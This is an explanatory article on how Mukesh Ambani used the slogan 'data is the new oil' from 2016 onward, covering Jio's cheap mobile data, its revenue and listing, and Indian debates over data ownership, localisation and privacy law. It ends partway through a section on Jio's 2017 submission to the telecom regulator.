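# Mukesh Ambani's "data is the new oil" argument about India's digital economy

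## What has Ambani said about data and oil, and where?

Mukesh Ambani is the chairman of Reliance Industries, an Indian company that made its money refining crude oil into fuels, plastics and polyester, then built a national mobile phone network called Jio. Since at least March 2016 he has told audiences that "data is the new oil". He first used the phrase to talk about the digital economy that Jio was about to enter, and later to talk about wealth that, in his view, Indians were losing to foreign technology companies. He did not invent the slogan, and he did not always mean the same thing by it or by the word "data".

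Ambani's late father founded Reliance. According to Fortune's *Indian Tycoon Goes From Drilling Oil to Mining Data* (2016), a Reuters report, Mukesh ran the group's first telecoms business in the early 2000s but lost it when he and his brother Anil divided the family's companies. Mukesh took energy and Anil took telecoms. Mukesh returned to telecoms in 2010, when he bought a small company, Infotel Broadband, on the day it won nationwide radio spectrum. By 2016 he was betting at least $20 billion on the resulting network. Reliance Industries reported record revenue of about ₹11.8 lakh crore (₹11.8 trillion) for the year in *Consolidated Results for Quarter / Year Ended 31st March, 2026* (2026). Oil still accounts for a very large part of that revenue, but the group's largest single source of profit is now Jio Platforms, the subsidiary that holds Jio and the other digital businesses, as Chandrasekhar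 (2026) points out in *For RIL, 2025-26 is the Year Energy Stopped Being the Dominant Business*.

Most accounts credit the slogan to Clive Humby, a British mathematician who helped create the Clubcard, the loyalty card of the supermarket chain Tesco. According to *Data as a commodity*, from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), "Data is the new oil" was the title of a speech Humby gave to a conference of the Association of National Advertisers in 2006. TDWI's *How Data Is (And Isn't) Like Oil* (2019), also a later account, gives the same name and year. O'Reilly's *Data Is the New Oil That Keeps 1:1 Marketing Running Smoothly* adds that Humby was thinking of raw, unrefined data, so refining was part of the comparison from early on. The same book quotes The Economist's verdict of May 2017 that data had replaced oil as the world's most valuable resource. Ambani had by then been using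 the slogan for more than a year and, unlike the many other executives who repeated it, he owned refineries.

### Two things called "data"

"Data" can mean mobile data or personal data. Mobile data is internet traffic over a phone network, which the operator sells by the gigabyte. An Indian phone user who complains of running out of data means this kind. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as location, purchases or viewing. Phone users produce it mostly without noticing, and companies collect it, as they do with a loyalty card like Humby's. Politicians who worry about Indians' data leaving the country usually mean personal data.

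The oil comparison fits both mobile data and personal data, which is probably one reason it has lasted. Mobile data is like the fuel a driver buys at the pump, while personal data is like an oil deposit under somebody's land, so it raises the question of who owns it.

A phone network handles both at once. In August 2016 a senior Reliance executive talked to Reuters about "Deep Packet Inspection", in which an operator looks inside the packets of traffic crossing its network and extracts information from them. What one could do with the resulting analytics, the executive said, was "mind-boggling". The same article, as Fortune published it, described Jio as a source of unprecedented information on how millions of Indians eat, shop and amuse themselves. (It also passed on a company insider's remark that the Jio logo is the word "oil" in mirror image.)

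### From petrol to soil, 2016 and 2017

Ambani used the slogan at the end of March 2016 at FICCI Frames, the annual conference of India's media and entertainment industry. Rediff's *Mukesh Ambani lists 5 mega trends that will define digital future* (2016) reported it on 31 March, and Adgully's *Reliance Jio entails investment of over Rs 150,000 crore* printed the whole speech. The fourth of the five "megatrends" he listed was abundance, with millions of songs and videos available anywhere and at any time. He said this abundance would make "intelligent analytics" become "the need of the hour", and added that, in his view, "data is the new oil, and intelligent data is the new petrol".

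In that passage, "data" means something that has to be analysed, which is much closer to personal data than to gigabytes, although Ambani did not say whose information he meant. Earlier in the speech, when he compared India's monthly consumption with the capacity of Jio's network, "data" plainly meant mobile data. The half of the line about petrol deserves more attention than it has had. Crude oil is no use to a motorist until it is refined, and Reliance made its fortune as a refiner. In this first version of the comparison, data drives growth as fuel does, and much of the value comes from the processing.

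Five months later, Reuters quoted Ambani as saying "For Reliance…data is the new oil", which makes the line sound like a company plan. Adgully's text has "To my mind" instead of "For Reliance". Rediff had introduced its quotation with the words "For the 'New Reliance'", so a reporter's introduction may have ended up inside the quotation marks, or Ambani may have departed from his script. The Reuters reporters took him to be explaining why he wanted to get closer to India's consumers, which is the personal-data reading.

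The slogan is often dated a year too late. Forbes India (2017), for example, attached it to a speech of February 2017, when Jio had been open to the public for five months and was growing very fast. But Ambani had already used it by March 2016, before the public could join Jio. According to The Quint, a trial for Reliance's own employees began on 27 December 2015, and Jio opened to the public on 5 September 2016. Ambani was therefore describing a market that he hoped to create rather than commenting on Jio's success.

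The February 2017 speech added population to the comparison, with people as the source of data much as an oilfield is the source of oil. Ambani gave it at the leadership forum of Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, on 15 February according to Businessworld. He called data a "new natural resource" and said a country needed "a lot of people to generate and use data". With 1.3 billion people, India was therefore "naturally blessed", as Governance Now's *Data is oxygen of digital life* (2017) reported. He no longer mentioned petrol, but he kept the idea that the raw material needs processing. Business Insider's *Data is the new oil and Indians shouldn't have scarcity of it* quotes him as adding that raw data "has to be processed".

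The headline of that report comes from another part of the speech, where Ambani said that Indians should not go short of data in quality, quantity or affordability. He must have meant mobile data, since people don't run short of their own purchase history or need it at a lower price. The reports differ on the metaphor. Business Insider and The Quint quote him as calling data oil in that sentence, while Governance Now quotes him as calling it the "oxygen of digital life". Oxygen suits the point better, since he was worried about people being cut off from a supply. He therefore used "data" in two senses in the same speech, praising Indians as producers of one kind and promising them plenty of the other.

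Ambani compared data to oil again on 27 September 2017 (date from Business Today's *Data is the new oil and India doesn't need to import it*, 2017), at the first India Mobile Congress. The telecom audience included the chairmen of two rival networks, Airtel and Idea, and the ministers for telecoms and IT, according to TelecomLead's *#IMC2017*. Ambani told them that data was the new oil and that "India does not need to import it. We have it in super abundance." Zee News' *Data is the new oil, India does not need to import it* has the fullest version of the passage, in which he also called data a new source of value and prosperity.

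India buys most of its crude oil abroad, so it is easy to see why the idea of an oil that the country has in plenty would appeal to an Indian audience. Ambani's boast about imports makes sense only if he meant personal data, the information that Indians themselves generate, because countries do not normally import network capacity the way they import crude. But his listeners could reasonably have thought he meant gigabytes, since the rest of the speech was largely about mobile data. In it he said that the mobile market was "overflowing with data" and called for high-speed data everywhere at affordable prices.

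On 1 December 2017, at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in Delhi, Ambani said that data was the new oil but "can also be the new soil". Zee Business' *Data is not only new oil, but also new soil* explains that he was calling for a "digital green revolution" in farming, a reference to the Green Revolution that raised Indian harvests from the 1960s. Digital technology would bring machinery services to farms of any size, help farmers use fertiliser, pesticide and water better, and let buyers trace produce from the farm to the consumer. The data involved would be mostly about fields, crops and shipments, so it is only partly personal, and it is not data in the sense of gigabytes. Soil is arguably the better metaphor, because data can be used repeatedly, as a field can, while oil burns only once. Ambani does not seem to have drawn that conclusion at the time.

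### Data as wealth

Ambani did not discuss who owns the data in these early speeches. At the Nasscom forum he urged India to stay "open" while other countries thought of building walls, and was confident that the country would overcome problems of security and privacy. Speaking to computer scientists at the MobiCom conference shortly before Diwali in 2018, in *India has pole-vaulted into global leadership in mobile broadband*, he still mentioned oil only as a fuel of the second industrial revolution and said nothing about the ownership of data. This is weak evidence, since a technical audience may have called for a different speech, but it suggests that he took up the question of ownership late in the year.

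Ambani's meaning had changed by 19 December 2018, when he told the Republic Summit in Mumbai that data was "the new oil" and "the new wealth", and that Indians should own and control India's data, as The Week (2018) reported from the news agency PTI. He repeated the passage almost word for word on 18 January 2019 at Vibrant Gujarat, an investment summit in his family's home state. In the text published in DeshGujarat's *RIL to double the investment and livelihood opportunities in Gujarat* (2019), he addresses Prime Minister Narendra Modi directly and asks him to lead a movement against "data colonisation", his term for foreign companies controlling Indians' data and profiting from it. Data in this argument means information about people and businesses, not gigabytes, and oil now stands for property that someone else is taking.

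Ambani then stopped mentioning oil for a while. At RAISE 2020, a government summit on artificial intelligence, he called data a "raw material" and a "vital national resource", according to The NFA Post's *Mukesh Ambani*, and said that "intelligent data is Digital Capital". He still distinguished between crude and refined data, as he had in his 2016 line comparing data to petrol, but without the comparison.

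### The 2021 revision

Ambani returned to the oil comparison on 3 December 2021 at the Infinity Forum, a financial technology event that India's regulator for international financial centres organised with Bloomberg. This time he explained where the comparison fails. Quartz quotes him as saying that data is indeed the new oil, but that "this new oil is fundamentally different from the traditional oil". He said traditional oil is extracted in a few places and so has made only a few countries rich, whereas data can be generated and consumed everywhere and by everybody. Data can therefore, he argued, "create value equitably, across sectors, across geographies and across economic classes". He went further, saying, "Every person can be a user, creator and owner of data," and concluded that the new oil "has been completely democratised and decentralised".

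This weakens the original comparison, especially the September 2017 version. Oil makes countries rich because few of them have it and the rest must buy it. If anybody anywhere can produce data, no country needs to import it, and India can no longer make much of the fact that it doesn't. India's remaining advantage is its size, which Ambani seems to have seen, because he turned to it next. In Adgully's *Blockchain is a technology I believe in & it's different from crypto*, the fullest account of the speech, he named India's population of 1.35 billion as its "unique advantage", followed by its digital networks. He also held that every country has the right to build and protect its own digital infrastructure, while asking for uniform global standards so that transactions could still cross borders. He was still making a national claim, but he now based it more on India's population and digital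 infrastructure than on any resemblance between data and oil.

Two years earlier, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president for global affairs, had attacked the comparison on different grounds. BloombergQuint's *Facebook VP Counters Mukesh Ambani, Says Data Is Not The New Oil* reported his September 2019 speech in Delhi, in which he said that data is not "a finite commodity to be owned and traded" and that if it has to be a liquid, water is a better one. Facebook had an obvious interest in data crossing borders freely, but Clegg's point about finitude is sound. A barrel of oil is gone once a buyer burns it, while two companies can hold copies of the same records. Ambani's revision deals with where data comes from and does not address this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to treat data as wealth that one country can take from another.

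The word "owner" is the weakest part of the revision. Everyone with a phone uses and creates data, but whether they own it is a legal question. *The Good Oil on 'the New Oil'* (Society for Computers and Law, 2018) argues that nobody can own data in the way that people own a chair or a dog. The claim is also hard to reconcile with what Ambani had said in 2018 and 2019, when Indians had still to win back control of their data. In December 2021 he spoke as if the decentralising had already happened, at a time when, as Quartz noted, the government had yet to bring its data privacy bill before the coming session of parliament. The most charitable reading is that he meant to describe what data makes possible.

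The petrol part of Ambani's comparison holds up best, though he had stopped using it. Reliance grew rich by refining crude it could buy, so it didn't need a country full of oil wells. If raw data is everywhere, the ability to collect it and turn it into something useful is scarce, because that takes networks, computers and a great deal of capital. This makes the promise of equal gains "across economic classes" much harder to believe, since few people own that infrastructure. Ambani did not address this difficulty at the Infinity Forum, but he told the audience that India had built a "digital pipeline" to almost all of its 600,000 villages and that Jio had taken the lead in building it.

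## How did the slogan fit Jio's cheap mobile data?

Jio's low prices fit the slogan better if the "oil" is users' personal data rather than the mobile data Jio sells. Jio could sell gigabytes cheaply, or give them away, to gain hundreds of millions of users, and then earn money from the services they used and from what it learned about them. Ten years later Jio has the users, but nearly all its reported revenue still comes from selling them connections.

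### From an empty network to 100 million customers

Ambani explained Jio's business to Reliance's shareholders on 1 September 2016, in a speech that Sahoo reproduced in *Full text of Mukesh Ambani's speech at Reliance Industries*. India's older operators had built their networks for calls and text messages and added internet traffic later. Jio's network ran only on 4G and carried everything, including calls, as internet data. A call uses very little data compared with a video, so Jio could make all calls within India free and charge only for data. By Ambani's figures, rivals charged about 60 paise (₹0.60) a minute for calls.

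A network like Jio's is very expensive to build, but carrying one more gigabyte costs very little. Unlike oil, which can stay in the ground until next year, network capacity that goes unused tonight is wasted, so an operator with spare capacity has good reason to sell it at almost any price. Ambani's plans included unlimited data at night to pass idle capacity on to customers.

On the day of the speech, Reliance Jio (2016) announced that it would start by giving everyone unlimited data, calls, messages and use of its apps for free, from 5 September to 31 December 2016. Ambani said the free months would let customers get comfortable with Jio's billing and payments and help the company find faults in the network. Meanwhile, Reliance's electronics chain offered 4G phones from ₹2,999.

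Jio then introduced paid plans, from ₹19 for occasional users to ₹4,999 a month for the heaviest. Ambani promised data at ₹50 a gigabyte, falling to ₹25 with heavy use, and compared this with a "base rate" of ₹4,000 to ₹10,000 elsewhere. That comparison overstates the discount, because by his own account the data packs on the market worked out at about ₹250 a gigabyte. Jio's price was still 80 to 90% lower than that.

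He also set his staff a target of 100 million customers. In February 2017 he announced that Jio had reached it in 170 days. *Industry Report for Jio Platforms Limited* (Dhamija, Gupta and Shaheen, 2026), which the consultancy Analysys Mason produced for Jio's share prospectus, also says it took under 180 days. The service was free for at least the first 118 of those days, so the number mostly measures demand for free data. Jio's share of India's broadband customers, about 43% by September 2017, is a better sign of success.

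Jio began collecting personal data when a customer signed up in a shop. It was moving sign-up to Aadhaar, India's national identity number, so that customers could leave with a working connection within 15 minutes. This also gave Jio a verified identity for each connection. Its television, film, music and payment apps could then record what the customer watched, listened to and bought, and Jio could learn more through the network traffic analysis that a Reliance executive had described to Reuters that August. Ambani presented the apps to shareholders as a benefit to customers. His only comment on the information passing through the network was that Jio handled it as securely as possible.

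### Data as oxygen

Ambani had already argued for low prices in the launch speech, five months before the Nasscom forum, by calling data "the oxygen of Digital Life". He reasoned that work, schooling, health care and banking were going digital and people without digital tools would fall behind, so a price that kept them offline would harm them. He even said that unaffordable data "shows disrespect for Life".

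The oil metaphor would have suited this argument poorly, because oil producers gain when oil is scarce and expensive. But the oil and air metaphors can work together, though Ambani did not present them this way to his shareholders. If mobile data is as plentiful as air, people will use a lot of it and, in doing so, produce the personal data that is supposed to be valuable like oil.

A phone company that took the oxygen argument seriously would have to keep prices low whatever its investors wanted and reach the poorest users too. In March 2026, 263.5 million Indian mobile customers still had no mobile broadband, according to Dhamija and colleagues, who attribute this mainly to affordability and access to suitable phones.

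### What happened to prices and use

The figures below come from India's telecom regulator, TRAI, by way of Dhamija and colleagues, except the last row, which multiplies price by use.

| | January–March 2016 | January–March 2019 | October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per gigabyte | ₹228 | ₹9.9 | ₹7.9 |
| Average use per month | under 0.2 GB | 7.5 GB | 25.7 GB |
| Users in the average | all mobile customers | data customers only | data customers only |
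| Implied monthly spending on data | under ₹46 | about ₹74 | about ₹203 |

The price fell by a factor of about 29 (228 ÷ 7.9), with nearly all of the drop coming by early 2019. Comparing average use in the two years gives an increase of at least 128 times (25.7 ÷ 0.2), but this overstates the change because only the 2016 average includes people who used no data. In the last quarter of 2025, Indian networks carried 71.6 billion gigabytes of wireless data for about 1.24 billion mobile customers, including those who used none. That is roughly 19 GB a month each, or at least 96 times the 2016 level.

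On this basis, the average customer's spending on data rose from under ₹46 a month to about ₹150. That is at least three times what customers paid when a gigabyte cost 29 times more, though part of the increase only replaces what they used to pay for calls. Cheap data can therefore be good business even if an operator knows nothing about its users.

Ambani seems to have expected Jio's customers to use far more data than Indians did at the time. He aimed for 100 million customers and forecast that they would use 2.5 billion gigabytes a month, or 25 GB each, when the average Indian used less than a hundredth of that. Average use across India took about nine years to reach 25 GB a month.

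Jio's own figure is higher still, at 42.3 GB per customer per month in January to March 2026, according to the draft prospectus that Jio Platforms issued in June. Jio divides all the traffic on its network, including home broadband, by all its customers, so the 200-fold rise from the 2016 average overstates the growth in mobile use. Reliance Industries' *Digital Services*, part of its annual report for 2025–26, says that Indian homes use almost ten times as much data as mobile users. If Jio's 27 million home connections follow that pattern, its mobile customers use about 29 or 30 GB each per month.

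The same problem affects comparisons with Airtel, Jio's main rival. Asia Tech Review's *Reliance Jio heads for record India IPO* reports that Airtel's customers use nearly 25% less data than Jio's, at 31.4 GB, but pay 20% more, at ₹257 a month against ₹214. However, Airtel's figures cover only mobile service. On a like-for-like count, the gap in data use would probably disappear, while the gap in revenue per customer would, if anything, widen.

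Jio earns ₹214 per customer for 42.3 GB, or about ₹5 a gigabyte, a tenth of the launch price. Yet revenue per user is rising. Operators raised their tariffs together in mid-2024, and Business Standard's *Jio listing in spotlight as telecom players weigh tariff increases* (2026) reported in September that revenue per user had kept growing over the past year without major changes to headline tariffs, as customers moved to more expensive plans. In its latest results, on 30 October, Jio reported a rise of 3.5% and gave no date for another tariff change, according to EconoTimes' *Jio Plans Overseas Network Push as Revenue Per User Rises 3.5%* (2026). Dhamija and colleagues expect the average Indian mobile broadband customer to pay about 63% more by 2031. That increase fits poorly with the talk of data as oxygen, although a gigabyte still costs less than half as much in India as in China.

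### Did free data drive out the competition?

Investors saw the threat to other operators at once. Airtel and Idea lost nearly ₹13,800 crore (₹138 billion) in market value after the launch speech, according to Business Insider India's *15 crucial points Mukesh Ambani made during his AGM speech*. The Morung Express' *Jio voice calls free forever, and pay lot less for data* reported that experts expected a shakeout. The older operators accused Jio of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until competitors leave and then raising prices.

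Airtel took the complaint to the Competition Commission of India, which dismissed it in June 2017. Indian competition law prohibits predatory pricing only by dominant firms, and the commission held that Jio, a newcomer facing several large operators, did not dominate the market. TRAI had also let the free offers stand. In February 2018 it issued its own predatory-pricing rule, which covered only operators with at least 30% of a market. The older operators challenged the rule, and the telecom tribunal struck it down that December.

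Ambani had already said in the launch speech that Jio's technology and scale let it provide services at a fraction of the traditional cost. He also accused the older operators of unfair play. He said 50 million calls from Jio customers to other networks had failed in a single week because rivals provided too few connections to Jio's network.

Whether Jio sold data below cost depends on which cost one counts. Free data brought in no money to pay back what Reliance was spending on the network. But carrying one more gigabyte on a half-empty network costs almost nothing, so by that measure even free data was barely below cost.

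India had about ten active operators before Jio and has four now, according to Dhamija and colleagues. Jio has half of all wireless broadband customers, Airtel 35%, Vodafone Idea 13% and state-owned BSNL about 2%. Vodafone Idea made an operating loss of about ₹31 billion in the year to March 2026. Free data does not explain all of this, because the market was crowded and 87% of customers were still on 2G networks. Free calls may well have hurt operators more than cheap data did, because operators with so many 2G customers depended on call charges.

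A price rise should follow predatory pricing, but so far it has been mild. Monthly bills have gone up, but a gigabyte costs less than it did in 2019. Jio Platforms made about ₹300 billion after tax last year, so today's prices are clearly above cost. If Vodafone Idea failed, Jio and Airtel would face much less pressure to keep prices this low. Reliance Industries now lists "irrational price competition" among the threats to Jio.

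### Where Jio's revenue comes from

Jio Platforms raised a record ₹30,213 crore (about ₹302 billion) from the public in October 2026, and its shares opened 21% above the issue price on 28 October (Baburajan, 2026, *Jio Platforms IPO*). A company that sells shares has to tell buyers how it makes money, so Jio's prospectus is a good test of the slogan as a business plan.

In its June draft prospectus, Jio Platforms calls itself a "technology platform" and counts "data and customer personalisation" among the things that make it India's gateway to the internet. But it reported its revenue for the year to March 2026, ₹1.47 lakh crore (₹1.47 trillion), as a single line of business. Connectivity brings in substantially all of it, according to EconoTimes' *Jio IPO Opens as Telecom Unit Contributes 87.74% of Fiscal 2026 Revenue* (2026), and the final prospectus gives no sales figures for individual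 digital products because Jio packages them with connections. Prepaid connections alone made up about 77% of revenue, according to figures in Bajaj Broking's *Jio Platforms IPO*.

Stockopedia's *Ambani’s Jio call requires perfect reception*, a Reuters Breakingviews column, says that Jio still earns 94% of its profit from its mobile subscribers. That figure appears to cover the whole telecom subsidiary, including home broadband, but the broad point holds. Twimbit's *jio a telco or a platform* is more hopeful and argues that Jio's growth is "no longer just connectivity". That may be right, but Jio publishes no separate revenue figure to check it against.

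Jio's services now seem to give people a reason to buy its data, although cheap data was supposed to bring in customers for the services. In the quarter to June 2026, the company counted 333.6 million monthly offers of video and music subscriptions inside its connectivity plans, which EconoTimes rightly distinguishes from subscriptions that people pay for separately.

Personal data should earn money most directly through advertising. Jio's filing lists advertising as a source of income alongside subscriptions and cross-selling, according to Business Standard's *Jio IPO*. Dhamija and colleagues report that Jio's advertising arm, JioAds, uses data from Jio's network, set-top boxes and apps to personalise advertisements on phones and televisions. They give no revenue for JioAds, but their estimate of the whole market suggests a limit on what it could earn. All digital advertising in India came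 to about ₹891 billion in 2025–26, about 60% of Jio's revenue, and much of that goes to Google and Meta, both shareholders in Jio Platforms. If JioAds won a tenth of the market, it would bring in about 6% of Jio's current revenue.

Jio can also profit from personal data even when it doesn't appear as revenue, for instance by using it to offer the right plan to a customer who is about to leave. Jio loses about 1.7% of its customers a month, compared with 2.4% of mobile customers at Airtel and 3.9% of customers at Vodafone Idea, but low prices could explain Jio's lower rate just as well as its use of data.

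## Who did he say should own Indians' data, and what did critics answer?

Ambani said personal data belongs to the person or business it concerns. He also said control of Indians' data should return to India, a separate claim that needs its own argument. Some critics accepted the first claim but attacked the second, while others doubted that Reliance would follow either principle.

He made the case at the Republic Summit in December 2018 and again at Vibrant Gujarat a month later. Put in order, it runs like this:

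1. Data is a form of wealth.
2. Data about a person or business belongs to that person or business.
3. Companies, especially foreign ones, hold this data and make money from it.
4. India should therefore bring the control and ownership of Indian data back home.

At Vibrant Gujarat, Ambani said that Gandhi had led India's movement against political colonisation and that Indians now had to launch one against data colonisation, The Week reported.

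He explained the second premise most fully in December, when he compared a company holding someone's data to a bank. According to The Week, he said a customer who puts money in a "fixed deposit locker" still owns it, so the bank can't gamble it on the stock market, keep the winnings and return only the original ₹100. He applied this to every corporation, "whether it be Indian or global", and said a company making money from someone's data must "transparently share with you the gains".

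The comparison combines two banking services with opposite rules. A locker is a safe-deposit box that the bank has no right to open, while a fixed deposit is in effect a loan to the bank, which uses the money and pays interest. Jio could not analyse what its customers watch under the locker rule, but could under the deposit rule if it paid them. The remark about sharing gains suggests that Ambani meant the deposit rule, though he did not say how much customers would be paid.

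Five months earlier, India's telecom regulator, TRAI, had already recommended that each user should own the personal data that companies collect, with the companies as "mere custodians" (reprinted in TRAI, 2024). TRAI's *Privacy, Security and Ownership of the Data in the Telecom Sector* (2018) also distinguishes ownership, which is a property right, from control, which is the power to make decisions about the data. Ambani combined the two in the phrase "controlled and owned". Some respondents to TRAI's consultation warned against relying on property rights alone, because anyone can copy data without limit.

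### From a person's data to a nation's

If a woman in Pune owns her purchase history, she can presumably give it to Amazon. Her ownership does not make the history India's. Ambani's first three premises support a rule that companies must ask her and pay her, but his conclusion about India needs another premise. His wording hid this gap, because in December he wanted "Indian wealth back to India" and in January he wanted it back "to every Indian".

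The most practical way to fill the gap is with an argument Jio had already made about enforcement. In its response to TRAI's consultation, Reliance Jio (2017) argued that privacy rules would be futile if companies could move data to places where Indian authorities had little jurisdiction, and it asked TRAI to make local storage compulsory. This is a decent reason to keep data, or at least a copy, within reach of an Indian court. But local storage does not bring any wealth home. Facebook could store everything in Mumbai, obey every Indian order and still send the same profits to California.

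IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, suggested in the same consultation that some data belongs to groups, pointing out that people already own some property individually and some collectively. A town's traffic patterns, for example, hardly belong to any one driver. But that would make the town the owner, not the nation. Nayantara Ranganathan of the Internet Democracy Project accused the government of confusing data that belongs to the country's people with data that belongs to the country. She added that groups within India often have conflicting interests.

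Ambani's supporters could also point out that a government has the bargaining power to negotiate with Google, which a single phone user lacks. According to Mishra's *Data as a national asset* (2024), a parliamentary committee used a version of this argument to defend localisation. But individuals would benefit only if the government passed its gains on to them, and Ambani did not say how it would do that.

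### What Indian law did

Indian authorities were already pressing companies to store data in India when Ambani gave his December speech. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered payment companies to keep all their payment data "in a system only in India" and gave them six months to comply. The bank's stated purpose was supervision rather than ownership.

The government's draft e-commerce policy of 2019 came much closer to Ambani's language. Mishra quotes its claim that Indians have a sovereign right to their data, which foreigners can no more share than they can claim "an Indian coal mine". The comparison suits national control better than personal ownership, since the government decides who may mine coal, not the people who live above it. In a 2019 speech in Houston, Prime Minister Modi called data "the new gold" and then boasted of how little a gigabyte costs in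 India, mixing up personal data and mobile data much as Ambani had.

The general data protection law, by contrast, moved away from localisation. A 2018 draft would have required companies to keep a copy of Indians' personal data in India. The bill that the government introduced in December 2019 limited localisation to "sensitive" and "critical" data. The government withdrew that bill in August 2022, and its next draft dropped the localisation clauses. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, companies may send data abroad except to countries that the government blocks. Ambani spoke after the central bank issued its rule and before the government relaxed the general law, but this timing is not evidence that he influenced either decision.

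The 2023 act calls a company that decides how to use personal data a "data fiduciary", meaning one that looks after something on another's behalf, which is close to Ambani's bank analogy. People can ask for a summary of their data and the names of companies that have received it. They can also have it corrected or erased, withdraw their consent, complain, and nominate someone to exercise these rights if they die. The government's rules of November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of these duties.

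In TRAI's terms, these rights give people control of their data but not ownership. The act gives people no share of what a company earns from their data and no right to move the data to a competitor. If a company breaks the rules, it pays the fine to the government.

### Indian companies and foreign ones

Business Standard's *Data protectionism* (2019), an editorial on the Vibrant Gujarat speech, agreed that Indians should own their data but called Ambani's distinction between Indian and global corporations "somewhat self-serving". It argued that if data is property, its owners should be free to give it to a foreign company that offers a better price or service, within the limits of national security. Otherwise the law would shelter a few Indian companies from competition at their customers' expense. The editorial called this a digital "Bombay Club", after the industrialists who sought protection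 from foreign rivals when India opened its economy in the 1990s.

In December, Ambani said that a person's data did not belong to any corporation, Indian or global. His defenders can cite this to show that his principle did not favour Indian companies, but his remedy of moving data back to India might still favour them, because it costs little for a company whose data centres are already there. The Diplomat's *The Realpolitik of the Reliance Jio-Facebook Deal*, by two researchers at India's Centre for Internet and Society, suggests that this was probably why large Indian companies supported localisation. Alibaba, a Chinese company with data centres in India, also supported it. Where a company kept its servers seems to have predicted its position at least as well as its nationality did.

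The editorial has its own weakness, because it assumes a market that barely exists. Companies usually present terms that an Indian customer must accept to get the service, rather than bidding for the customer's purchase history.

Raja Mohan (2019), in *Raja Mandala*, treated Ambani's speech as part of a worldwide effort by private capital to set the rules of the digital age. Jack Ma of Alibaba wanted fewer barriers to online trade, which would help Alibaba sell abroad. Tim Cook of Apple wanted a strict American privacy law, which would hurt Google and Facebook more than Apple. Ambani, who planned to take on Amazon and Walmart in retail, wanted Indian data under Indian control.

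A self-interested argument can still be right. The privacy law Cook backed might be good for Americans even though it suits Apple, and Ambani's proposal might likewise be good for Indians. Raja Mohan's comparison is more useful as advice to the government, which he thought had to weigh the interests of consumers against those of companies, and the interests of Indian companies against those of foreign ones.

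### Oil, water and what a country can lose

In his September 2019 speech, Nick Clegg objected that data, unlike oil, is not finite, and he also attacked data localisation. According to ThePrint's *Facebook counters Mukesh Ambani's claim that 'data is the new oil'*, he said that data becomes valuable by flowing freely, and that holding it within borders would turn an "ocean of innovation into a still lake". He warned that India was missing out on international arrangements for sharing data about serious crime. Clegg did not name Ambani, as The Telegraph's *Oil and data don't mix in world of Facebook and Ambani* (2019) noted, but he was clearly responding to him.

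Facebook had a great deal at stake in India, where it had more than 328 million users and its subsidiary WhatsApp had 400 million. It also wanted to launch payments through WhatsApp, which would bring it under the central bank's storage rule. Deccan Herald's *Big oil, big data and the shape of water* replied that private companies had taken over water supplies in many countries too, often with bad results for the public. It added that Facebook made its money by commercialising user data. Facebook's support for the free flow of data is also odd, given how closely it guards its own records.

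Clegg's point still weakens the comparison with colonialism. A company that copies Indians' records leaves the originals where they were, unlike a colonial power that ships cotton abroad. Ambani's best answer is that India still loses the profit, because the foreign company earns money from the records and keeps others from using its copy. That complaint is reasonable, but taxes or competition law might address it better than a rule about where data is stored.

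### Colonisation from within

Mishra, a sociologist who studied policy documents and speeches, makes a more radical objection. He argues that the Indian government and its corporate allies object to foreigners extracting data, but not to extraction itself. He draws on scholars who compare treating human life as a free raw material to the colonial fiction that inhabited land belonged to nobody. For them, the problem begins with the idea that data is like oil, and replacing Meta with Reliance doesn't change that idea.

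This fits what Ambani said in 2017, when he called data a "natural resource", better than what he said in 2018, when he insisted that it already had an owner. A company's nationality can also matter in practice, since Indian courts and regulators can more easily reach one based in Mumbai. Mishra's method is good for showing how officials and executives talk, but it cannot show whether Indians fare better or worse when an Indian company holds their data.

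For *Our data, ourselves* (2025), Dutta and Mazumdar held four online roundtables with ten activists and academics, turned them into a podcast series and added media reports. The activists cared less about where data is stored than about knowing how others use it. One said that a photograph taken for a driving licence should not be used in a criminal investigation. The activists feared the Indian state as well as foreign companies, and thought the 2023 act made a "false promise" of control.

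The study's ten participants, all from the world of digital rights, do not represent Indian phone users. Activists and legal scholars from Muslim minority groups declined to take part because the subject was too sensitive, so the study lacks some of the people with most to fear from police use of data. But the objection is sound whatever the size of the sample. Ambani argued for protecting people from corporations but offered them no protection from the state, although local storage makes it easier for the state to access their data. Jio went further in 2019, when, according to The Diplomat, it told TRAI that internet services should give law enforcement decryption keys and full access to user data on request, which would weaken users' control over their data.

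### Facebook and Google buy in

In April 2020, seven months after Clegg's speech, Facebook agreed to pay $5.7 billion for 9.99% of Jio Platforms. Google followed in July with an investment of $4.5 billion, according to Janata Weekly's *From Atmanirbhar Bharat to Reliance India*. Scroll.in's *What use will India's internet revolution be* argued that the corporations Ambani had warned against had now "co-opted" him.

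An essay from the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, defended the Facebook deal. It said that Facebook was buying a minority stake without control, that it was not acquiring data through the deal, and that Ambani had already promised to keep Indians' data in India. It also accused most of the deal's opponents of partisanship and conflicts of interest.

The essay does not mention the foundation's ties to Reliance. The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020) reports that the think tank began in the early 1990s under the oversight of Ambani's father and that Reliance has been by far its largest donor. It adds that the foundation says it is independent. Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received between January to March 2025* (2025), which lists donors back to 2016, shows that Reliance gave ₹8.07 crore (about ₹81 million) in the first half of 2020, or 85% of the foundation's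 domestic contributions for that period. In May 2026, Reliance Foundation (2026) announced a joint study of villages with the think tank.

On data specifically, the defence has support from less friendly writers. The Diplomat reported that both companies denied having a data-sharing agreement, though neither ruled out a future one. Facebook also gained a seat on the board of Jio Platforms. But Reliance kept control, so "co-opted" is too strong, and selling shares does not in itself hand over customers' data.

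But a shareholder can profit from data without seeing it. Facebook's stake entitles it to about a tenth of whatever Jio Platforms pays its shareholders, including any profit from Indians' personal data. Ambani had asked for the wealth to return to India as well as the data, and the deals worked against that by giving foreign investors a claim to part of the wealth. In his defence, the deals also brought billions of dollars into India and helped Reliance pay off its debts.

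### What Jio offers its own customers

Jio's treatment of its customers is a better test of the bank comparison than its choice of shareholders. Jio set a fairly high standard in its 2017 submission to TRAI. It argued that companies should not use personal data commercially without explicit consent, and that people should be able to see their data and have it returned and destroyed. It also said a person's rights should outrank those of the company holding the data, except where national security is at stake.

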